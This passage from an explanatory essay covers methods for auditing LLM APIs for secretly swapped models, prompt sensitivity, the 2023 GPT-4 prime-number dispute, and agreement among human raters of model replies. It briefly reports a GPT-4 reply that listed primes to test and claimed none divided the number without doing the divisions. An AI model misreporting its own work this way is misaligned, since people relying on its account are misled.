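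Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from the summer of 2024, in which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven services gave replies that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Most of the study's precautions address the problems described above. A service failed only if its replies differed from those of two acceptable versions of the model and at least half of ten repeated tests agreed. Where the researchers used three sets of prompts, they divided the acceptable risk of a false alarm by three, as Bonferroni's correction requires. They also disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's services passed.

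### Newer detectors

Those services and models are now out of date, and the test has known weaknesses. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when they replaced smaller models with compressed copies, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time. They also warned that differences in the software used to run a model can make the test report a change when the model is the right one.

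*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service, which it compares with 100 from a trusted copy. The test scores each reply by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, then ranks the service's reply among the 100. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common over many prompts. With 100 prompts, this test was usually better at detecting differences than the earlier one, though neither could reliably detect the mildest compression.

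*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the role of chance by giving the service and the trusted copy the same random seed, the number that determines the draws in sampling. If the service is running the same model as the copy, the two should then choose almost exactly the same tokens, and in experiments over 98% matched. The method detected heavy compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text.

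Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, avoid random draws by reading the probabilities that some services report for each possible next token. They send the letter "x" and compare the average probabilities over time. On their own benchmark of small alterations, they could tell an altered model from the original 92% of the time when given one of each, compared with 67% for the method of Gao and colleagues. They checked 189 services every hour for up to about four months and found 37 suspected changes, but none of the companies they contacted confirmed any.

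Checking the same service every hour means testing it thousands of times, so the usual 5% significance threshold would have produced constant false alarms. The researchers reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum.

Few services report these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model can make it pick the same word every time. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either word on each of five such prompts, and a tester sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model would repeat its first word across all three replies to every prompt only about once in 1,000 attempts.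 With five prompts and three replies to each, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. A public record of updates confirmed one of these changes, in which a company had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), the newest of these studies, by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, questions whether tests should look for exact equality. Honest companies choose different temperatures, hidden instructions and repetition penalties, all of which change the text. Its method allows for these differences when setting the threshold for an alarm, then looks for individual replies that remain surprising. In the paper's main comparison, with 200 requests, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues had no power to detect a service that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. TokenRhythm's method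 had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, but it had none in one of the others.

A company that tests its own product deserves some suspicion, but TokenRhythm fixed its thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the replies it had collected from real services. It also corrected for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, which loses less statistical power than Bonferroni's. Few reports from testers include either safeguard.

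### Whether the difference matters

A detector can flag a difference that no user would care about. Zhu and colleagues found that the test by Gao and colleagues rejected one service every time because each reply was missing a space at the start. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Cai and colleagues compared several models with compressed copies on standard benchmarks, and most of the scores were close. A large Llama model scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. But compression lowered a smaller Llama model's score on a set of mathematics problems from about 20% to 15%. Knowing that a model has been compressed is therefore not enough to tell whether it has become worse at a particular task.

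The size of the statistical difference between two sources' text is only a rough guide to how much their accuracy differs. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found a moderate relationship between the statistical difference and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.392), with one accounting for about 39% of the variation in the other. Some pairs of sources produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both got nearly every problem wrong in different ways.

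*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial services that claimed to provide well-known models, and cautions that passing it does not prove that a service provides the model it claims to. The test covers only the prompts in the sample, so a model could continue Wikipedia passages exactly as before and still have become much more willing to help users who falsely claim to be doctors.

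A developer learns little from a test that detects any difference between a new version of a model and the old one. The developer changed the model on purpose, so the replies will differ, and a good detector will confirm this given enough of them. Chauvin and colleagues say that change detection aims to respond to "any change, however small". This is useful for catching a company that secretly swaps models, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a new version.

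Gao and colleagues' method could also compare one feature instead of the whole text, such as whether a program works or whether a reply flatters the user. Missing spaces then no longer affect the result, but the method loses most of its advantage over counting, and someone has to choose the feature and decide how large a change would matter. Detecting a rise in flattery from 5% to 10% takes 435 conversations with each version, while detecting one from 5% to 6% takes about 8,160.

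## How far a result depends on the tester's own prompts

Sample-size calculations usually assume that a tester's prompts are a fair sample of what users will ask. But testers write their own prompts, often only a handful, and many use the same ones on every new model. Even a tester who judged every reply perfectly might have reached a different verdict on the same model with different prompts. This risk is fairly small if the new prompts only reword the old ones, and much larger if they ask for something else.

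### Changing the words but not the meaning

Much of the worry about trivial prompt details goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and the text after it. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 text-classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

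The layout could also change which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points under one layout, it lost by at least two points under another about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both the win and the loss were statistically significant. A tester who tried only one layout could therefore find a statistically significant difference that another layout would reverse.

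These models are long out of date, and the scoring may have exaggerated the problem. For most of their results, Sclar and colleagues checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the others, rather than looking at what it wrote. *Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the reported sensitivity to this kind of scoring. With this scoring, Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on which of 12 prompt templates the researchers used. When another model judged whether Gemma's written replies were correct, Gemma's average was about 90%, and the standard deviation across templates was only half a percentage point.

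Better scoring made the averages steady, but individual answers still changed. For each of six benchmarks, human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked in all 12 ways. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 88% of the questions on a test of short factual questions, but for only 52% on a very hard science test. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the wording probably caused most of these changes. The researchers take the figures as further evidence that templates hardly matter. That conclusion is fair for an average over hundreds of questions, where gains and losses mostly cancel, but they may not cancel for a tester who asks five hard questions.

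Stronger models can also be sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save money, so the effect may differ with more reasoning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes performance as highly sensitive to the form of a prompt, though the largest gaps it cites come from Llama 2.

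All these results concern accuracy, while testers often report on a model's manner or values. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is closer to what testers do, because it gives models dilemmas, such as whether to attend to an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain on both. The researchers had a model rewrite the prompts in natural English, ran each accepted rewrite four times, and compared the choices on 262 matching pairs of prompts. They concluded that the results were robust to these rewrites, but warned that other rewording could still affect them.

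### Asking for what a particular user wants

A prompt can also leave things out. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, uses the term "specification fragility" for failures that arise when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. Users may know what they want, but the model has to fill in whatever they didn't write down. If two models fill in the missing details differently, which one seems better can depend on whether the tester tends to write short or detailed prompts.

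Itzhak and colleagues studied these habits and then tested whether those habits change the outcome. Of the 51 people in their survey, most of whom had vibe-tested a model, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing models' replies side by side. When asked how they judged replies, 92% chose correctness, 59% chose clarity and 41% chose fit with their way of working. The respondents volunteered through social media, and only 6% were non-technical, so these figures describe enthusiasts better than ordinary users.

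The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models (20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles). They chose these for variety, so the sample isn't representative. They used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the passages in which someone had tried a model on a specific task, and then checked the results. In these reports, people adapt both the prompt and the standard by which they judge the reply. They vary the task, the background they give and how much they leave unsaid, and they differ in how much they care about things like clarity and tone.

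Itzhak and colleagues wrote profiles of a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. They took 100 short Python problems from a benchmark and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one as each of these users might have asked it. One original problem asked for a function to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version also asked for an explanation that assumed only basic Python, code to copy into a notebook, and a few small experiments to try. As a control, the researchers reworded the original problems without adding anything about the user.

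Pairs of models then answered every version. If only one reply passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, up to three language models judged the replies against each other on seven qualities, taking the user's profile into account. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

| User profile | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Neutral rewording |
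|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

Personalising the prompts reversed the preference for the beginner and the intermediate learner, while neutral rewording changed little. The same thing happened when GPT-5.1 was compared with the older GPT-4o, where GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose from 9% to 94%. Between two Qwen models, however, the larger one won 54% of comparisons for the beginner with all three kinds of prompt.

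Both GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B solved about 94% of the original problems, so the preferences were mostly about how they presented their solutions. GPT-5.1 tended to be concise, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. The original prompts didn't ask for an explanation, so GPT-5.1 often gave little, and the judges marked it down on the beginner's behalf. It became much more competitive when the prompt asked for an explanation. Adding one to three words, as in "write a simple function", raised its share of the beginner's preferences from 3% to 16%, which suggests longer prompts alone don't explain the shift.

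The 3% is a valid result for beginners who type a bare request, and the 77% applies only to those who explain at length who they are and what they need. Itzhak and colleagues did not measure how many real beginners write each kind of prompt. A tester who always writes detailed prompts could therefore sincerely recommend a model that disappoints people who don't.

The size of the reversal is uncertain, mainly because language models did the judging. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons without knowing which model had written which reply. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the model judges 89% of the time. On personalised prompts, agreement fell to 40% among the students and 50% with the model judges. That part of the check covered only eight comparisons, and the students found the long replies exhausting to read. The researchers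 call it inconclusive and accept that biased judges may explain some of the shift. The students didn't check any comparisons between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, which produced the figures in the table.

The judges comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B also included both models. Without their votes, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner still rose from 7% to 72%. But when a Qwen model wrote the personalised prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1's share rose only from 4% to 40%. This is a large shift, but it did not change which model the beginner preferred.

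The experiment covered only coding requests with a single reply. In a real conversation, a beginner who got a terse answer could ask for an explanation, which might narrow the gap. The wording of the request could matter more in other subjects, where correct replies are harder to identify.

### Why a new prompt is worth more than another run

A tester who worries about chance may run the same few prompts many times. This helps less than it seems to, because the behaviour rate varies from prompt to prompt. If a tester chooses m prompts at random from the prompt distribution and runs each one k times, the variance of the average result is

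σ²(prompt)/m + σ²(rerun)/(mk)

Here σ²(prompt) is the variance of the behaviour rate between prompts, and σ²(rerun) is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more often reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of runs on half of all prompts and never on the other half. The average rate is 20%, and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.2, so σ²(prompt) is 0.04. The total variance of a single yes-or-no result with a 20% rate is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so σ²(rerun) is the remaining 0.12.

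If a tester runs five prompts 20 times each, the variance of the average is 0.04/5 + 0.12/100, or 0.0092. The average of 100 independent conversations would have a variance of 0.16/100, or 0.0016. The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would be as informative as the tester's 100, which here is 0.16 ÷ 0.0092, or about 17.

| How the tester spends 100 conversations | Standard error | Effective sample size |
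|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts, 20 runs each | 9.6 points | 17 |
| 20 prompts, 5 runs each | 5.7 points | 50 |
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 4.0 points | 100 |

However many times the tester reran the five prompts, the effective sample size would never exceed 20. More runs would give a more precise rate for each prompt, but five prompts would still be a small sample of what users ask.

Results that show no flattery can be especially misleading. There is a 1 in 32 chance that all five prompts come from the half on which the model never flatters. The tester would then see 100 conversations without flattery and might conclude from the rule of three that the rate is probably below 3%, when it is 20%. With 100 different prompts, the chance of seeing no flattery would be practically zero.

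Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether one alarming reply was a fluke, or how often a dangerous prompt succeeds, but they give little information about other prompts. A new prompt also doesn't always count as a separate one in the formula. Five questions about different business plans may all produce much the same behaviour, and would then be closer to five runs of one prompt. The formula also covers only error from chance, so adding prompts won't correct for a tester choosing different subjects from those users choose.

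Using the same prompts for two versions of a model can remove much of the variation between prompts from the comparison. Suppose the average flattery rate and its variation are roughly as above for both versions, and the tester runs five prompts on each version, 20 times per prompt. The standard error of the difference is 13.6 points if the prompts differ between versions. It falls to 4.9 points if the tester uses the same five and the change is equally large on all of them, because an unusually provocative prompt raises both results. This is a strong reason to keep a fixed set. But the change may be large on some prompts and absent or reversed on others, and a narrow set can then give a precise estimate that is wrong for most of what users ask.

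### The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had got worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, while that of the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

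Differences this large over 500 questions couldn't plausibly be due to chance, but they could be due to the choice of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that answered yes every time without doing any arithmetic would have scored 100%.

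They therefore tried 500 composite numbers in the same range, from 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so that the models couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the models checked for divisors. In one reply, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it needed to try and claimed that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

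The supposed decline depended entirely on the mix of numbers in the test. If half had been prime, a model that always answered "prime" and one that always answered "composite" would both have scored 50%. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so on numbers picked at random from that range, always answering "prime" would score about 11% and always answering "composite" about 89%. On such a test, the same change in GPT-4 could have looked like a large improvement.

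Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, but its behaviour had clearly changed. The June version ignored an instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 821 characters to four. Someone reading a few of these replies would have noticed the change straight away but might have misjudged what it meant.

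The same study reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues explained that the June version had started adding quotation marks before and after its code, which stopped it from running. They did not remove the marks and check whether the programs worked. As with the probability scores in studies of prompt layout, the rigid scoring counted a difference in presentation as a failure.

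Chen and colleagues had warned that one set of questions doesn't fully cover a task, and they were right that the models' behaviour had changed a lot. But they mistakenly described the March version as very good at identifying primes and the June version as very poor, even though every number they tested had the same correct answer.

The users who complained may have noticed a real problem. A change in behaviour can break prompts and software that used to work, even if the model could still do the job when asked differently. But people who use a model for months also notice more of its limitations, which could make an unchanged model seem worse. A test on 500 prime numbers couldn't show which explanation was right.

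### Personal prompts and fixed sets

The best argument for letting testers write their own prompts is that such prompts resemble real work. A lawyer who asks about a familiar area of law knows what a good answer looks like and what a client would need from it. Standard benchmark questions leave out much of that context. The experiment by Itzhak and colleagues suggests that this can make a model look less useful to beginners than it would be if they explained what they wanted. For people choosing a model for their own use, their own prompts are probably the better guide, because they resemble what those people will ask the model.

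Testers who help a company decide whether to release a model know far more about language models than most users do, and they may phrase requests so skilfully that they rarely see how the model handles a vague one. Their reports are also hard to compare. If one tester asks about poetry and another about tax, they may disagree even if their tastes are the same, because they saw different behaviour. A tester's interests also change over time, so a new version may seem different because the tester has started asking about something else.

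A fixed set of prompts avoids the last two difficulties and makes results comparable, but it doesn't make the questions any better. The 500 prime numbers were also a fixed set, and that test shows why a set should include cases that call for opposite answers. A tester who checks for flattery with only bad business plans can't distinguish a model that judges plans well from one that criticises everything. Adding some good plans would reveal the difference.

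The choice between comparable prompts and fresh ones is hardest when the old version of a model is no longer available, because the tester can compare new replies only with the old ones and must reuse the prompts that produced them. While both versions are still available, a tester can write new prompts about anything that seems suspicious and send them to both. Narayanan and Kapoor could test the March versions on composite numbers because OpenAI still offered them in July.

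## How much experienced testers disagree

Even testers who read identical replies can judge them differently. Published studies of agreement mostly involve doctors and other professionals rather than an AI company's own testers, and these raters usually follow written criteria. Testers who form an impression from free conversation see different replies and have no shared criteria, so they probably agree less.

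### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

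Suppose two testers compare 100 pairs of replies and choose the same winner in 71 of them. If each tester picks each model half the time, they would agree on about 50% of pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.42. The testers would get about the same result if they agreed on 42 pairs and tossed coins for the other 58, since about 29 of those tosses would match. On a common scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

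Chance agreement is much higher when one verdict is rare. Suppose two testers each flag 10 of 100 replies as harmful, but only two of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 84 replies, but chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so kappa is only 0.11. Almost all their agreement is on replies that neither flagged. They agree on only 2 of the 18 replies that at least one of them flagged as harmful, and harmful replies are what a company wants to know about.

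*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how models behave as counsellors, compares two experts' verdicts on 100 dialogues with those of a model acting as judge. Raw agreement was between 77.9% and 86.8%, while kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39. The paper describes this as strong alignment, but the kappa values are too low to support that description.

### Professionals judging the same replies

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest effort to have professionals compare whole pieces of work. It covered 220 tasks from 44 occupations. For each task, people in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Agreement between two graders averaged 70.8%.

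Unlike in the example above, graders could also declare a tie, and a tie from one grader and a win from another counted as half an agreement. Graders who chose the model, the human or a tie at random, each equally often, would score 56% on this measure. The same correction for chance would then give 0.34 instead of 0.42. By either figure, the graders agreed much more than they would by chance, but they still often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a kappa, which they consider less suitable for scores of this kind.

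Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from the human's. Two successive versions of a strong model are likely to be harder to tell apart, so agreement between testers comparing them may be lower than 71%. MT-Bench (2023), an early test of chatbots, reported agreement of over 80% between people, but they were judging short replies from models that are now obsolete.

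Narrower questions don't guarantee closer agreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, collected by OpenAI for HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical replies. For each judgement, a physician read a model's reply and decided whether it met one stated criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians answered yes 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

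Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found even less agreement among three psychiatrists. The psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote each one. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies. The correlation was 0.295 for active listening, the scale with the most agreement, and 0.087 for how well replies stated the limits of an AI.

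Despite these figures, the psychiatrists' scores were not far apart, with a typical score about half a point from the average of the three. But if most replies are of similar quality, even small disagreements between raters can hide the differences between replies. Testers face the same problem when a new version of a model closely resembles the old one.

Agreement also depends on which quality people are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts coded 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64). Still, a company that knows its testers agree about warmth can't assume they also agree about sycophancy.

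Experts in other fields disagree too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes several ways in which people who should reach the same judgement disagree.

- Level noise arises because some people are stricter than others. One tester gives every model a seven and another gives every model a five.
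- Pattern noise arises because people weigh cases differently. Two testers may be equally strict on average, but one minds flattery and the other minds long replies, so they rank the same models in a different order.
- Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency. A tester might have given the same reply a different verdict the day before, or after reading a worse one.

If the three kinds of noise are independent, their variances add up to the total noise variance. A tester who is equally harsh on two versions of a model still compares them correctly, but pattern and occasion noise can change which version seems better.

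In the HealthBench data, level noise, or differences in how readily physicians said yes, accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in their answers. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 15.8% of the variance to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise.

The last figure is too high because their calculation has no separate term for the individual case, so the noise includes real differences between replies that physicians agreed about. The rate of split cases gives a better estimate. With yes-or-no answers from pairs of physicians, the variance within cases is half that rate, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Total noise is then about 62% of the variance, and pattern and occasion noise about 60%. Their main conclusion still holds after this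 correction, since physicians rarely disagreed simply because one was stricter than the other.

The psychiatrists disagreed more than HealthBench's raters did. On the scale for stating an AI's limits, one gave an average score of 3.8 and another gave 2.1. The design may explain part of the difference, because HealthBench's yes-or-no questions about specific criteria leave less room for raters to differ in strictness than a five-point scale, on which each rater has to decide what deserves a three. With only three psychiatrists, one strict rater also has a large effect.

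There is much less evidence on occasion noise, because none of these studies reports having a person judge the same reply twice. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports having four model judges each rate the same conversations five times. Each judge's agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98, while agreement between the four was 0.78, so the judges differed more from one another than from their own repeated ratings. People's consistency may be different, since tiredness could lower it and remembering their earlier ratings could raise it.

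But inconsistency can't explain all of the disagreement. The psychiatrist who averaged 2.1 gave 332 of the 360 replies a two. Someone whose standard for that scale drifted much from day to day would not have given such uniform scores.

### Staff surveys in Anthropic's system cards

The figures closest to testers' impressions come from surveys of Anthropic staff, who use the models heavily at work. For its Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026), Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

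Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher estimates. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with believing that the model could replace a researcher. One was that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic says that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary therefore gives the result as none of 16.

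METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this survey in its external *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. METR also thought that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though the summaries it saw gave no reason to suspect strong pressure. The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring answer, since one table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

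Anthropic had a fair reason to query inconsistent answers, but it queried only the people whose answers implied a more capable model. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question in the opposite direction, so following up with everyone could have moved answers both ways. Following up with only one side can turn a split into a consensus without making the result more accurate.

The answer options also hid disagreement. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% gave the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the survey.

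Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview and did not follow up with them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had the last time. Anthropic may be right, but its suspicion is a weak reason to discount the answers, given how the earlier conversations came about. The groups are also small. If the 16 people in the first survey were a random sample of staff, the 5 who initially gave the higher estimates would be compatible with anywhere from about 14% to 56% of all staff holding them.

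Staff disagreed even more about productivity. With Opus 4.6, their estimates of the improvement ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times their output without it. The median was 100%, but a few very high estimates pulled the mean up to 152%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that estimates varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times their output without the model. Very high estimates affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean.

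Part of that spread may be real, since a model can help one person's work far more than another's. Part may also come from people interpreting the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the system card doesn't define productivity uplift. A 4x uplift could mean that the model helps Anthropic as much as if each of its technical staff could do four hours' work in one, which is a very strong claim. Someone could also report 4x just because they write code in a quarter of the time.

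People's existing beliefs about AI may also affect how high or low their ratings are overall. METR (2026) surveyed people about AI's effect on the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects that the staff had in mind earlier findings that people's sense of how much AI speeds them up differs from the measured effect.

### Telling a mistake from a difference of standards

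Two testers who disagree may both be judging well. A beginner and an experienced developer need different replies from a coding model, so testers judging on their behalf should disagree. But if a tester misses a factual error or forgets the criterion, the disagreement comes from a mistake. Researchers usually can't tell which has happened from one set of verdicts.

The psychiatrists' interviews are an unusually clear example of testers applying different standards. On the scale for an AI's limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strict psychiatrist gave a two to 163 of the 170 replies that the lenient one gave a four. More practice would not have closed this gap, because both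 applied their standards consistently.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement generally reflects coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error. That goes further than their evidence supports, because nobody rated a reply twice and people can usually give a sensible explanation for their scores afterwards, even careless ones. The paper is also unclear about the two scales for harm. They describe five as the best score on every scale, but interpret the strict psychiatrist's high scores for harm as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more danger. If five was the best score there too, the strict psychiatrist saw less danger than the others, which doesn't fit well with the account of a uniformly demanding rater.

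In a better design, all testers would judge the same saved replies, so that differences between their judgments couldn't come from the prompts or from random variation in the replies. The testers would work from written criteria, and some replies would reappear a week later, unannounced and mixed with new ones.

The replies that testers judged twice show roughly how much disagreement to expect from inconsistency alone. Suppose each tester repeats an earlier verdict 80% of the time. Two testers with identical standards and the same amount of inconsistency should then agree with each other about 80% of the time. If they agree only 71% of the time, the nine-point gap suggests a lasting difference between them. Inconsistency would produce the other 20 points of disagreement even if they shared every standard.

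Written criteria help show what a lasting disagreement is about. The psychiatrists' scale combined a question of fact, whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI, with a question of policy, whether every reply should. Averaging a four and a two on that scale gives a three, which is neither psychiatrist's view. If testers answer the two questions separately, a disagreement about the fact is probably a mistake, since two careful readers should be able to agree on it. A disagreement about the policy needs a decision from someone at the company with the authority to make it.

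Good criteria can produce agreement even among raters who aren't experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria that researchers developed with psychologists and psychiatrists for judging replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Using these criteria, raters who weren't specialists reached substantial agreement. This shows that people could apply the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were the right ones, since a group can agree closely because its criteria leave out whatever is hard to judge.

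Testers also need to know what situation a reply is meant for. In the HealthBench data, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A company can supply missing context fairly easily, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

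### What averaging several testers gains

Where testers share a standard but apply it unevenly, averaging their scores cancels much of the noise. The reliability of a single tester's scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the replies. If that share is r, noise makes up the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k independent testers leaves the real differences alone and divides the variance of the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is

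r ÷ [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single tester has a reliability of 0.3, about the level of the psychiatrists' best scale, five testers together have 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68. The psychiatrists' overall figure was 0.269, and the formula gives 0.525 for all three together, as Jafari and colleagues report. On the scale for an AI's limits, a company would need 42 psychiatrists for a reliability of 0.8, and their average would still be a compromise between incompatible standards.

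Averaging experts' judgments also makes a model judge look better than it should. *What Users Cannot See* warns that a model can agree more closely with the average of two experts than the experts agree with each other, because the average contains less individual noise. This closer agreement doesn't mean the model is a better judge than either expert.

The formula works only if testers' errors are independent, and discussion before scoring makes them less so. If a senior colleague remarks that the new version seems cold, five testers may all look for coldness and find it. Let ρ be the correlation between any two testers' errors. The variance of the noise in the average of k testers' scores is then (1 − r) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], and adding testers doesn't reduce the shared part, (1 − r)ρ. The table uses a reliability of 0.3 for a single tester and compares independent errors with errors correlated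 at 0.5, a value chosen only to illustrate what discussion might do.

| Number of testers | Reliability with independent errors | Reliability with errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With errors this correlated, five testers who talk first are less reliable as a group than two who don't. They would also look more reliable, because shared errors count as agreement. The correlation between two testers' scores would rise from 0.30 to 0.65, and the Spearman–Brown formula would then give the group a reliability of 0.90, when the true figure is 0.42.

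So testers should write down their scores before they hear anyone else's. They can still discuss the criteria beforehand, as the psychiatrists did, provided that they practise on replies outside the test. Discussing the scores afterwards is also useful, because it can show that two testers understood a criterion differently or that one noticed something the others missed. If testers then want to change their scores, the company can keep both sets.

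Averaging several testers' judgments reduces the error from chance in the model's replies only if the testers use different conversations. If five people read the same 20 conversations, averaging can reduce the noise in their judgments, but the sample is still only 20 conversations. Averaging is the wrong way to treat a report that the model can do something dangerous, because one saved conversation is enough to prove it.

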